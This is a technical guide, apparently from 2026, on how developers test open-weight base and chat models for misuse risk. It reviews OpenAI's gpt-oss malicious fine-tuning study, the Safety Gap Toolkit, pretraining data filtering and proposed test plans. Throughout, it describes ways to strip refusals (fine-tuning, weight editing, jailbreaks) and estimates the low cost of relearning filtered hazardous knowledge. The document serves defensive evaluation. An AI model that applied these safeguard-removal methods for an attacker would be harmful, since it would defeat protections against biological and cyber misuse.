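METR (2025) made 17 of the 22 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine of these as adopted, while METR counted eight as implemented and one as partly addressed. OpenAI adopted five of METR's seven suggestions for making the attack stronger but only two of its six for extra tests. The review covered only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, which may partly explain which suggestions it adopted.

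METR reviewed the method and results but didn't judge whether OpenAI should release the model. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says it didn't change its conclusions, though it removed a reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request. The review is useful evidence that outsiders found and fixed weaknesses in the test, but METR didn't repeat the test independently.

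METR's most important criticism was that the results are hard to interpret because OpenAI hasn't published the scores that would place a model at High. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds in advance, but didn't share them. Much of the argument therefore depends on the comparison with o3, which is below High, so a model that does worse should be too.

That inference is weaker than it looks. METR points out that o3 had already beaten expert baselines on three of four biology tests. The case that o3 and gpt-oss were below High therefore relied heavily on the fourth, ProtocolQA. TroubleshootingBench gives it some further support, since o3 scores below the experts there too. A developer that publishes its thresholds before testing would avoid this problem.

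### The starting checkpoint and the limits of the test

All the malicious fine-tuning started from a near-final version of the chat model. This was reasonable for a release that contained no base model, although Jack Morris soon rebuilt an approximate one from the smaller gpt-oss model. The study therefore doesn't show what an attacker could do with OpenAI's real base model, and developers who publish their own base models can't rely on its conclusion.

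The results give some hints about what might happen if the training started from the base model. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from the browsing tool. A base model has few refusals to remove and probably has most of the knowledge, but an attacker would have to teach it to use a browser and answer at length. On cyberattack tasks, the chat model failed mainly because it was poor at working through long tasks. A base model would presumably start out worse at this and need much more training to catch up.

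For the same money, an attacker might get further with the base model than with the chat model if post-training suppressed some hazardous knowledge or made the chat model hard to fine-tune. Nobody can determine this from the chat model's results alone.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge other ways they may have underestimated the attacker. Their cyberattack data set had no examples of flaws unknown to a program's maker, and their supporting software was simple. They also didn't try further pretraining, which might have restored some of the hazardous material OpenAI had filtered out.

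METR notes that the review excluded actors with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. It gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains a model for its own purposes and then publishes the weights, which someone else misuses. Publishing a base model makes this more likely, because such companies often prefer to start from a base model.

### What the release adds to existing models

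OpenAI also estimated the marginal risk of gpt-oss over other open models. For a given test and attacker's budget, this can be written as

M = W_new − W_old,

where W_new is the highest harmful-capability score an attacker could reach with the new release, and W_old is the highest they could reach with what is already available. If M is zero or negative, the release adds nothing on that test.

OpenAI measured W_new with malicious fine-tuning but didn't fine-tune the rival models in the same way, so its estimate of W_old is too low. Suppose the new model scores 50 after this fine-tuning and a rival scores 47 without it, so the new model appears to add 3 points. If the same fine-tuning would have raised the rival to 50, the new model adds nothing.

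Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this bias and reduced it in some tests. They used prompts to get around the rival models' refusals, and they compared the unmodified gpt-oss with the other open models, all without browsing. The earlier finding that another open model came close to gpt-oss on most biology tests comes from this fairer comparison. The remaining bias overstates what gpt-oss adds, which makes OpenAI's conclusion that the marginal risk is small more believable. The later conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* states the conclusion as a belief that the net new harm is "limited".

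Treating o3 as something attackers already have would be less cautious. OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what someone could get by tricking the public version or splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking questions. A real attacker would have to keep doing this without losing their account. An attacker running a model on their own machine doesn't face that risk, so releasing the weights of a model that only matches o3 could still make misuse easier.

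Marginal risk also depends on when the model is tested. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during testing, and both were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology. If OpenAI had finished testing a few weeks earlier, it would have reported a larger marginal risk for the same model.

Wallace and colleagues share thezvi's worry that small steps add up. If each of ten releases scored 3 points above the last, every developer could report a small marginal risk while the best open model's score rose by 30 points. A test report should therefore also give the absolute score and compare it with a limit that doesn't change when a rival publishes a stronger model.

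Some of the abilities that these tests count as harmful are also useful for defence. CBS News reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the guardrails on closed models had blocked its work. This defensive value doesn't lower W_new, but whoever decides on the release should weigh it separately.

### Runs to add when the base model is public

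If the release includes a base model, the tester has to attack it too and count the worse result, as with the harm scores earlier. Which model is worse may depend on the attacker's budget. In an invented example, an attacker with $1,000 might reach a score of 40 with the chat model and 30 with the base model, while one with $1 million might reach 50 with the chat model and 55 with the base model. Testing only at the smaller budget would suggest that releasing the base model adds no risk.

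Before training the base model for biology or cyberattack, the tester has to post-train it as an attacker would, so that it can follow instructions, reason at length and use tools. OpenAI's study didn't have this stage.

| Starting point | What the tester does | What the run measures |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | Tests it as released | What ordinary users can get |
| Chat model | Removes the refusals | Ability that the refusals were hiding |
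| Chat model | Removes the refusals, then trains it for one field of harm | The worst case from the chat model |
| Base model | Prompts it with worked examples | What a misuser can get without training |
| Base model | Post-trains it without safety tuning | How much of the chat model's skill an attacker can rebuild |
| Base model | Post-trains it, then trains it for the same field of harm | The worst case from the base model |
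| Rival open models | Repeats the same steps | What attackers can already get |

The post-training run is the hardest to interpret because a poor result may be due to either the base model or the tester's training recipe. Comparing the retrained base model with the chat model on harmless tasks of similar length and difficulty would help to distinguish these causes. If the retrained model is far worse than the chat model at ordinary programming, for example, its cybersecurity results are poor evidence of what a better-equipped attacker could do.

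A developer can limit this uncertainty by post-training the base model in two ways. Repeating its full post-training without the safety tuning would give a high estimate, since few attackers would have the same data and software. Using only public data and outputs from the published chat model would give a lower and probably more realistic estimate. If both scores are below the danger level, it doesn't matter much which is closer to the truth.

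These runs cost far more than a refusal test. A small developer may be unable to afford all of them, but it can start with the cheaper ones. If the chat model without refusals already exceeds the limit, a run that starts from the base model can't make the release acceptable.

### The Safety Gap Toolkit

Smaller developers can also use existing software. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, presents a free package that removes a model's safeguards and compares the model before and after. The package can fine-tune a model on harmful data, fine-tune it on harmless data to imitate an accident, or edit the weights directly so that the model no longer represents refusal in the usual way.

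They call the difference in dangerous capability before and after this removal the safety gap. Measuring it directly would take realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, which nobody can safely publish. They therefore estimated dangerous capability as

E = a × c,

where a is the model's accuracy on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge that Tamirisa and colleagues also used, and c is the share of dangerous requests that it complies with. They wrote a new set of 1,111 requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks to measure c. The safety gap is E without safeguards minus E with them.

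They tested the Llama 3 chat models at 1, 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 chat models at 0.5, 1.5, 7, 32 and 72 billion. In both families, the gap grew with size. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but it typically raised compliance from under 5% to as much as 95%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model was an exception, complying much more often even before the attack.

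With safeguards, most of the Llama models had an E below 0.05, whatever their size. Without safeguards, the accuracy figures imply an E of about 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest, at 95% compliance. A developer who looked only at the finished models would have wrongly concluded that scale made no difference to the risk.

Those values understate the effect of size, because a model that guesses on WMDP still gets 25%. Replacing a with (a − 0.25) / 0.75 corrects for guessing, and changes 55% to 40% and 85% to 80%. The largest model then has about twice the usable knowledge of the smallest, rather than about one and a half times. Testers who use the toolkit to compare sizes should make this correction.

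The product multiplies compliance with dangerous questions by accuracy on harmless ones, so it will overestimate the danger if the model is worse at answering dangerous questions, as Dombrowski and colleagues note. WMDP can't measure whether a model could carry out a long cyberattack, so E is much narrower than the tests that OpenAI used.

The method of removal affected how useful the models remained. Fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, while editing the weights barely changed it. A tester who tries only fine-tuning may therefore test a less capable model than an attacker would use. The researchers' hardware couldn't handle the weight edit on the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, so its result comes from fine-tuning a compressed copy.

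None of the tested models was a base model. *TamperBench* compared base and chat models, but only up to 8 billion parameters. The toolkit's accuracy test should be fairly easy to extend to base models, because it reads the probability of each answer letter and doesn't need the model to follow an instruction. Measuring compliance would require giving the model worked examples or some training first.

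### Tests of open-weight models in 2026

Government institutes have since tested much stronger open models. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly examined Kimi K3 and reported their findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot AI had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Testing before the weights are published is good practice, because the developer can still change its plans.

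Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, a test of writing software exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. TechInformed reports that the institutes ran only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, and based their estimate of its overall capability on ExploitBench alone. The institutes switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed American models, so the comparison reflected ability more than refusals.

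AISI separately tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on short cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty and on simulated networks. The nonprofit SaferAI also tested GLM-5.2, which refused none of the offensive cyber or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Meta lists chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks on the model card for *Muse Glimmer 30B*.

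| Model | Tester | Checkpoint tested | Malicious fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (2025, for comparison) | OpenAI | Near-final chat model | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Chat model, before the weights were public | Unconfirmed |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | Chat models | Unconfirmed |
| GLM-5.2 | SaferAI | Chat model | Unconfirmed |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | Chat model | Unconfirmed |

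Other tests may exist, and developers may have run some without publishing them. If a model doesn't refuse, an ordinary capability test gives the same information as OpenAI's first stage, but it doesn't measure what specialist training would add.

Leaving the base model out of testing matters most for DeepSeek V4-Pro, because Xiaomi's comparison suggests that DeepSeek has published one. A test of the chat model alone gives a lower limit on what an attacker could do with that release. Kimi K3's model card lists no base model, so a test of the chat model covers the checkpoint that most attackers would start from, but not the modified versions they could make from it.

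## Test safeguards built in during pretraining

Hardening the chat model can't raise the resources an attacker needs above c_base, the amount needed to misuse the published base model. A safeguard added during pretraining is in the base model and carries over to every chat model made from it, so it can raise both c_base and c_chat, the amount needed to misuse the chat model.

The best-tested safeguard of this kind is pretraining data filtering, which removes hazardous material before training. The developer also has to screen the post-training data, or the chat model may learn from it what the filter removed.

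### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered its data

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to train models with little knowledge of biological weapons that were otherwise normal. They had to screen hundreds of millions of documents with little compute, so they built a two-stage filter. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. A text search then flagged the roughly 8% of training documents that contained at least two of these terms.

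Keywords alone are a crude filter, since a newspaper report on a flu outbreak may share many words with a virology paper. The second stage used a small text classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, to remove flagged documents that it scored as probably hazardous. Because the classifier ran only on flagged documents, it took less than 1% of the computing used to train the models.

The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" models, they skipped the classifier and deleted every document the keyword search flagged, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the annealing documents. The "weak filter" models used the same filtered pretraining data, but the classifier checked the flagged annealing documents, which reduced removals there to 5.0%.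 None of the models had instruction tuning, so the results apply directly to the kind of base model a developer might publish.

### What the filtered models knew

On the biology part of WMDP, the obvious test, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter versions. One has 868 questions and excludes any that three other models could answer from the options alone.

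In the other version, with 1,076 questions, the model never sees the options side by side. For a question q and a possible answer a of n tokens, the tester calculates

s(a) = (1/n) Σ log p(a_i | q, a_1, …, a_{i−1}),

and marks the question as correct if the right answer has the highest s. Dividing by n keeps short answers from winning just because they are short. On this version the filtered models scored at about the level of chance.

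Filtering was less effective on the multiple-choice version. It lowered the score relative to the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking lowered it further. Circuit breaking is a post-training defence that trains a small adapter to scramble a model's internal activations when it processes hazardous text.

Filtering did little harm to the models' general ability. The researchers tested them on 53 of the 57 MMLU subjects, school and college biology, and three tests of reading and everyday reasoning, and found no overall loss outside biology. TAR, by contrast, reduced general ability. But the filtered models were weak for their size, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on WMDP biology. A stronger model might be able to infer more of the missing material from the ordinary biology left in its training data.

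### How the filtered models held up

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by training them on the same kind of scientific text that the filter had removed. Two of their four runs changed all the weights, and two used LoRA. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, while earlier defences had usually failed within several hundred steps. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing about the hazard.

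Encyclopedia articles are an easy test of harmless training, though, because a biotechnology company would fine-tune on biology. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to that case in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They removed all viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text, then fine-tuned a filtered model of 3 billion parameters on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. This closed 63% of the original gap between it and the unfiltered model in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead. Harmless training in a neighbouring field can evidently restore part of what a filter removed, though language models may behave differently.

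Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using hazardous text in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each answerable from the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt containing the abstract. A developer who publishes the base model would also have to apply circuit breaking to that checkpoint, which researchers usually want unmodified.

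O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper can read it without a model's help. That is a fair reply when one abstract contains the answer, but it is less convincing when someone has to combine twenty technical papers, which the test didn't cover.

### Why halving the biology data did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss. According to Wallace and colleagues, the company reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, and cut several biology data sets to about half their size.

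One test of the cut to gpt-oss's pretraining data compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general ability but without the same cut, after refusals had been removed from both. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss would have done worse in biology than expected from its general scores, but its biology scores were in line with them.

This doesn't necessarily contradict *Deep Ignorance*, which tried to remove all the hazardous documents rather than a random half of the data. Suppose ten documents contain the same fact. If a developer drops half of all documents at random, the chance that all ten disappear is 1 in 1,024. If a filter catches each hazardous document 99% of the time, the chance is 0.99^10, or about 90%. Real filters tend to miss similar documents together, so the second figure is optimistic. A model trained on five copies of a fact instead of ten will probably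 still learn it.

The subject matter may have differed as well. Biology data sets consist mostly of harmless biology, and halving them removes both harmless and harmful material. The comparison also provides little evidence about the filters from GPT-4o, since o4-mini may have had them too.

Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers might gain little from giving gpt-oss more biology text. This is plausible for text like the half that OpenAI kept, but it doesn't follow for material that the filters removed altogether.

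A mention of filtering on a model card is weak evidence that the developer removed dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists "pretraining data filtering for harmful content" among the safety measures for Beam, a recent language model. The filters it describes cover duplicates, sexual content and personal data, so they wouldn't keep a base model from learning about biological weapons. The report leaves detection of individual harms to future work.

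### Teaching refusal during pretraining

Safety pretraining adds refusals to the pretraining text, which changes how a base model tends to behave. Filtering instead affects what the model knows. The *Safety Pretraining* project produced SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, found that SafeLM's instruction-tuned version and two other open models gave many more harmful answers under attacks that involved no training. O'Brien and colleagues found that models from the *Safety Pretraining* project did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models.

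Filtering may have worked for biology but not here because a model can lose its tendency to refuse without learning anything new, whereas it has to learn a missing fact from some source. On this view, safety pretraining still helps people who build products directly on a base model and don't want harmful answers, but a developer shouldn't count it as protection against a deliberate attacker.

Filtering can also affect how well safety tuning works later. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge, then trained the models to refuse medical questions. The model trained with whole documents removed could hardly tell medical questions from ordinary ones, and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The model trained with only medical words and phrases removed refused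 medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, without a notable rise in other refusals. Testers of a filtered release should therefore check whether the chat model refuses too many harmless questions.

### What it costs to undo a filter

Ten thousand steps sounds like a lot, but the attack was cheap. O'Brien and colleagues report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 processors. Maiwald and colleagues read this as the time for all four runs and put a single full run at about 10 processor-hours, or $50. The arithmetic supports them. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so one run needs

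6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 operations.

An H100 working at 34% of its peak speed, the rate Maiwald and colleagues assume, would finish in ten to eleven hours. A higher estimate of about $200 is closer to the price of all four runs together.

O'Brien and colleagues write that their models resisted up to 10,000 steps of the attack, while Maiwald and colleagues treat those steps as enough to recover the lost performance. This difference hardly matters for judging the cost, because neither $50 nor a few times that would stop anyone with the skill to run the attack.

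Collecting the data may be the harder part. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP data sets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they expect good data on a truly hazardous subject to cost tens of thousands of dollars and take much expert time. The $200,000 includes writing the test questions, so the text alone cost less. If the knowledge is in published papers, the data may cost very little. If it is mostly practical experience that experts seldom write down, collecting it could cost far more than the computing, but then the base model probably learned little of it from the web.

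There is also an upper limit on what any safeguard in the weights can achieve. An attacker won't pay more to repair a filtered model than it would cost to get an equally dangerous one some other way, so the protection is at most

min(C_relearn, C_scratch, C_other),

where C_relearn is the cost of teaching the filtered model what it missed, C_scratch is the cost of training a comparable model from the beginning, and C_other is the cost of misusing another available model.

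The *Deep Ignorance* models were trained on about 1,800 times as many tokens as the attack used. At the same price per hour, training one from scratch would cost about $90,000, so C_relearn was well under 1% of C_scratch. Better methods could in principle narrow that gap but are unlikely to close it, because training from scratch means learning grammar, history and everything else, while an attacker who starts from the filtered model only has to add one subject.

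C_scratch also falls every year. If cheaper hardware cut it by a factor of 1.4 a year, $90,000 would become about $33,000 after three years. If better training methods raised the factor to 4.2, it would become about $1,200. These figures cover only computing and leave out the skill and failed attempts that training from scratch involves, so the real ceiling is higher.

For most developers, C_other matters more, because filtering protects very little if a rival has already published an equally capable unfiltered model. Filtering protects most when the new model would be the most capable available, or when other developers filter too.

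### Does a filter hold better in larger models?

The $50 attack targeted a model much smaller than today's leading open ones. How the cost grows with size depends mainly on whether larger models need more text to relearn the missing subject. Maiwald and colleagues used the same filter on their protein models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and measured the computing needed to restore each to the level of an unfiltered model.

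| Parameters | Computing needed to recover (10^18 operations) |
|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Less than 0.04 |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 |

If the cost C is proportional to N^k, where N is the number of parameters, the middle values from 150 million to 3 billion parameters give a k of about 1.3. Between the two largest models alone, k is about 1, with a range of 0.7 to 1.2. The most expensive recovery cost less than $80.

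Language models show a less encouraging pattern. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed medical text from the training data of four models and counted the tokens of medical papers needed to bring each back to the level of an unfiltered model. It took 0.13 million tokens at 113 million parameters and 0.10 million at about 1 billion, so the number didn't grow with model size. An attack on a larger model still takes more computing because each token does, but the increase is only proportional to the number of parameters or slightly less.

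Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed a smaller share of their pretraining computing to relearn medicine, but Maiwald and colleagues found that the share of tokens needed for relearning rose with size in protein models. Part of the disagreement comes from how much pretraining data the models received. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text, so a fixed amount of relearning became a smaller share, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of data.

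The $50 attack on a 6.9-billion-parameter model would cost about $7,000 on a trillion-parameter model if k is 1, and about $32,000 if k is 1.3. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond the sizes anyone has tested, and a mixture of experts would be cheaper to attack than a dense model of the same size. They suggest that filtering a very large model's training data could deter an individual with little money, but not the attacker OpenAI imagined, who had a seven-figure budget.

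A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, and the *Deep Ignorance* attack used three thousand times as many. The measure of recovery also makes a big difference. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered when it predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered one, while O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about facts. A model can probably improve quickly at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, long before it knows much medicine, so a tester checking for dangerous knowledge should use factual questions.

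### Going further than deleting documents

A document filter misses hazardous sentences in otherwise harmless pages and discards the harmless parts of the pages it removes. Rathi and Radford reduce both problems by removing individual words and phrases instead. At 1.8 billion parameters, their filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For a model trained with a document filter, the fraction was about 1/30.

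The 7,000 figure describes the model before anyone attacks it, and relearning was much easier than one would expect from it. Undoing the word-level filter took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, the post-training method compared with TAR earlier, and undoing the document filter took only 1.5 times as many. A developer who reports a figure for the model before an attack should also report how many tokens it takes to undo the filter.

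Glarou and Jaggi added active suppression to a document filter. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on the most medical of the removed documents, in the direction that made the model worse at predicting them. In simplified form, the extra step is

θ ← θ + cη∇L_F(θ),

where θ is the weights, L_F is the loss on the removed text, η is the current learning rate and c sets the strength. Ordinary training moves against the gradient, and this step moves along it.

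| Parameters | Tokens to recover, filter alone | Tokens to recover, filter and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

The trend is promising, and the loss on general text hardly changed, but the absolute numbers are tiny. At the efficiency assumed earlier, training a model of this size on 2.09 million tokens would take one H100 less than a minute. All the models eventually recovered, and nobody has tried the method on a hazardous subject or a large model. O'Brien and colleagues tried a related idea, mixing false statements about biological threats into the annealing data of some models, but found no convincing improvement over filtering.

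*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid choosing between a filtered model and an unfiltered one. During pretraining, most of what the model learns about each hazardous field is directed into a small separate module. A developer could delete those modules before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for vetted users. In a test on an 800-million-parameter model, the version without the modules resisted fine-tuning about as well as a filtered model. The fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger one to recover part of the lost ability.

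### Skills that a filter can't separate

Filtering training data suits hazards that depend on specialised facts found in a small share of documents. Much of the work in a cyberattack relies instead on general coding skill. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same understanding of code as fixing it, and no developer of a coding model will remove code from the data. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) uses coding as its example of a valuable ability that people can also use for attacks.

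Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity among their hazardous fields, but they separated research papers and left ordinary code in the main training data. They measured how well the model predicted such papers, so their result doesn't show that it became worse at breaking into systems.

Hazardous knowledge is harder to separate from harmless knowledge in cybersecurity than in biology. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which marks hazardous sentences with a special token instead of deleting them, needed an extra set of harmless security documents for its cybersecurity experiments but no equivalent set for biology. According to the paper, ordinary security knowledge is closer to the hazardous kind, which makes a model more likely to refuse legitimate questions.

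Long attacks also depend on skills that models largely learn in post-training, as GLM-5.3 suggests, and a pretraining filter doesn't remove those. Fraud, harassment and political manipulation are hard to prevent by filtering because they need little beyond fluent writing and some knowledge of people, which a language model learns from almost all of its training text.

A developer can still filter out data on a few narrow parts of cybersecurity, such as collections of working malware. But a filtered base model with no knowledge of biological weapons may be as useful for network intrusion as an unfiltered one, so a test result in one field is not evidence about the other.

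### Three things to measure on the base model

A tester needs to find out what the base model knows about the hazard, how quickly it learns what it doesn't know, and what it can do when someone supplies the missing information.

| Measurement | Suitable test | Misleading result to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Expert-written questions, with worked examples and without visible options | A low score because the model can't follow the format |
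| Relearning | Score after increasing amounts of training, on hazardous text and on harmless text from a neighbouring field | A fast recovery in predicting text that doesn't extend to answering questions |
| Use of supplied material | Questions with the relevant documents in the prompt, before and after fine-tuning | A good score from copying one sentence |

All three need a model to compare against. Ideally it would have the same design and training but no filter, though few developers can afford to train one at full size. They could instead train a filtered and an unfiltered model at each of two or three smaller sizes and look at the trend, as Maiwald and colleagues did. An older unfiltered model from the same family is a cheaper substitute, but any difference may come from something other than the filter.

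For relearning, a single number such as "10,000 steps" isn't enough, because the length of a step depends on how much text it contains. A tester should report the whole curve of score against tokens, and convert the point where it crosses the danger level into money with

cost = 6ND × price per processor-hour / operations per processor-hour,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. The cost of finding the data belongs beside this figure, as a separate estimate. If the curve never crosses the danger level, the report should give the largest attack that the tester tried, since a bigger one might still succeed.

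The tester should repeat the knowledge test on the chat model. If the chat model scores much higher than the base model, post-training probably reintroduced material about the hazard, and an attacker can get it from the chat model.

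## Write the test plan and report the results

A skilled attacker will use whichever published checkpoint takes the least effort, so a test plan starts with a list of every file the developer intends to publish. Besides the main base and chat models, the list should include compressed versions, adapters and intermediate checkpoints. Testers can record each file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, so anyone can later confirm that the published weights are the ones that were tested. If the developer changes a checkpoint after testing, testers need to repeat the most important tests.

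Before the first run, the developer should write down the hazard score at which it won't publish for each field of harm. It should also list the attackers it has in mind, for example people with $1,000, $100,000 and $1 million to spend. The testers then use the same budgets on every checkpoint. The tests they need depend on what the developer plans to release.

The tables below give each test one of three priorities. A release shouldn't go ahead without the tests marked "essential". Tests marked "if relied on" check a claim the developer uses to justify the release, such as that filtering removed dangerous knowledge. A developer who doesn't make that claim can skip the test. Tests marked "useful" improve the product or help other people use it, but will rarely change the decision to release.

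### A chat model on its own

| Test | Checkpoint | Question it answers | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests in ordinary wording | Chat model as released | Does it refuse what it should and answer the rest? | Essential |
| Text jailbreaks found with access to the weights | Chat model as released | Will refusals hold for businesses that run it unchanged? | Essential |
| Hazard tests | Chat model without refusals | What can it already do once it stops refusing? | Essential |
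| Hazard tests after malicious fine-tuning, at each budget | Chat model | What is the worst an attacker could make of it? | Essential |
| Hazard tests after an attempt to rebuild the base model | Base model rebuilt from the chat model | Does withholding the base model help? | If relied on |
| Relearning tests | Chat model | How much would it cost to restore filtered knowledge? | If relied on |
| Hazard tests after the same malicious fine-tuning | Best existing open models | What does the release add? | If relied on |

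Rebuilding a base model takes time and skill, but the developer can get an early indication by maliciously fine-tuning the real one, which it already has. If the real base model stays well below the limit, a rebuilt one probably will too. The margin is necessary because a rebuilt model may keep skills from post-training that the real base model never had.

The test plan for Apertus, a family of open models, includes several of these tests. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the developers test every release candidate by hand before publication. For scenarios with malicious users, they also test an abliterated copy, whose weights they have edited to suppress refusals. Three outside organisations get early access. One of them, the Swiss government laboratory Spiez Lab, tests whether the model helps with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The safety lead then recommends for or against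 release.

The Apertus developers test abliterated copies, in which refusals are suppressed, to confirm that dangerous capabilities are absent. These tests can't confirm that, because they show what a model can do now but not what it could do after specialist training. Still, the developers' rule of testing every release candidate is a good one, and it would cover a base model if they treated it as a candidate.

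### Base and chat models together

| Test | Checkpoint | Question it answers | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard tests after malicious fine-tuning, at each budget | Base and chat models separately | Which is worse, and at what budget? | Essential |
| Hazard tests with worked examples in the prompt | Base model | What can someone get without any training? | Essential |
| Hazard tests after post-training without safety tuning | Base model | How much of the chat model's skill can an attacker rebuild? | Essential |
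| Hazard tests after attacks that use both checkpoints | Base and chat models together | Is the pair more dangerous than either model alone? | Essential if either score is near the limit |
| Harmful and harmless requests, and text jailbreaks | Chat model as released | Does safety tuning protect users and businesses? | Essential |
| Attacks on the hardening | Chat model | Does it protect skills that the base model lacks? | If relied on |
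| Relearning tests | Base model | How much would it cost to restore filtered knowledge? | If relied on |
| Knowledge tests | Base and chat models separately | Did post-training put filtered knowledge back? | If relied on |
| Hazard tests after the same malicious fine-tuning | Best existing open models | What does the release add? | If relied on |

Attacking each checkpoint separately can miss attacks that use both, such as training the base model on the chat model's answers or merging the two sets of weights. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) list merging and distillation among the changes that can impair a model's safety, and note that researchers have not yet tried them as attacks on tamper-resistant models. The risk from combining two checkpoints of the same model is therefore unknown, and a developer whose separate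 scores are close to the limit shouldn't assume it is zero.

Attacks on the chat model's hardening are a lower priority when the base model is public, because they matter mainly for skills that are expensive to rebuild. For knowledge that both models share, testers should spend the money on attacking the base model instead.

Testing the base model need not delay the release. It exists before post-training starts, so testers can attack it while the developer is working on the chat model. A bad result is also easier to act on then, because the developer can still withhold the base model or change the post-training.

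### A base model on its own

| Test | Checkpoint | Question it answers | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard tests with worked examples in the prompt | Base model | What can someone get without any training? | Essential |
| Hazard tests after post-training without safety tuning | Base model | What could an assistant built from it do? | Essential |
| Hazard tests after malicious fine-tuning, at each budget | Base model | What is the worst an attacker could make of it? | Essential |
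| Relearning tests | Base model | How much would it cost to restore filtered knowledge? | If relied on |
| Hazard tests after the same malicious fine-tuning | Best existing open models | What does the release add? | If relied on |
| Safety tuning with public data, then ordinary requests | Assistant made from the base model | Can a business make a safe product from it? | Useful |
| Harmless text for the model to continue | Base model as released | How often does it produce harmful text that nobody asked for? | Useful |

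This plan doesn't include a jailbreak test, because a base model has no safety tuning to bypass. It also doesn't measure the refusal rate, for the reasons given earlier.

The post-training run is harder to judge here than in a joint release, because a developer without its own chat model has to compare the retrained base model with another company's chat model of similar size.

The safety-tuning test is for businesses that will build on the base model. If a developer tunes the model on a standard public data set and the resulting assistant still gives dangerous answers to ordinary questions, publishing that result would warn small companies that a quick round of safety tuning won't be enough.

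### What jailbreak tests show when the base model is public

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Someone who can run and modify a public base model has little need for one. Jailbreak tests on the chat model are still worth doing, mainly for the businesses that will run it as shipped.

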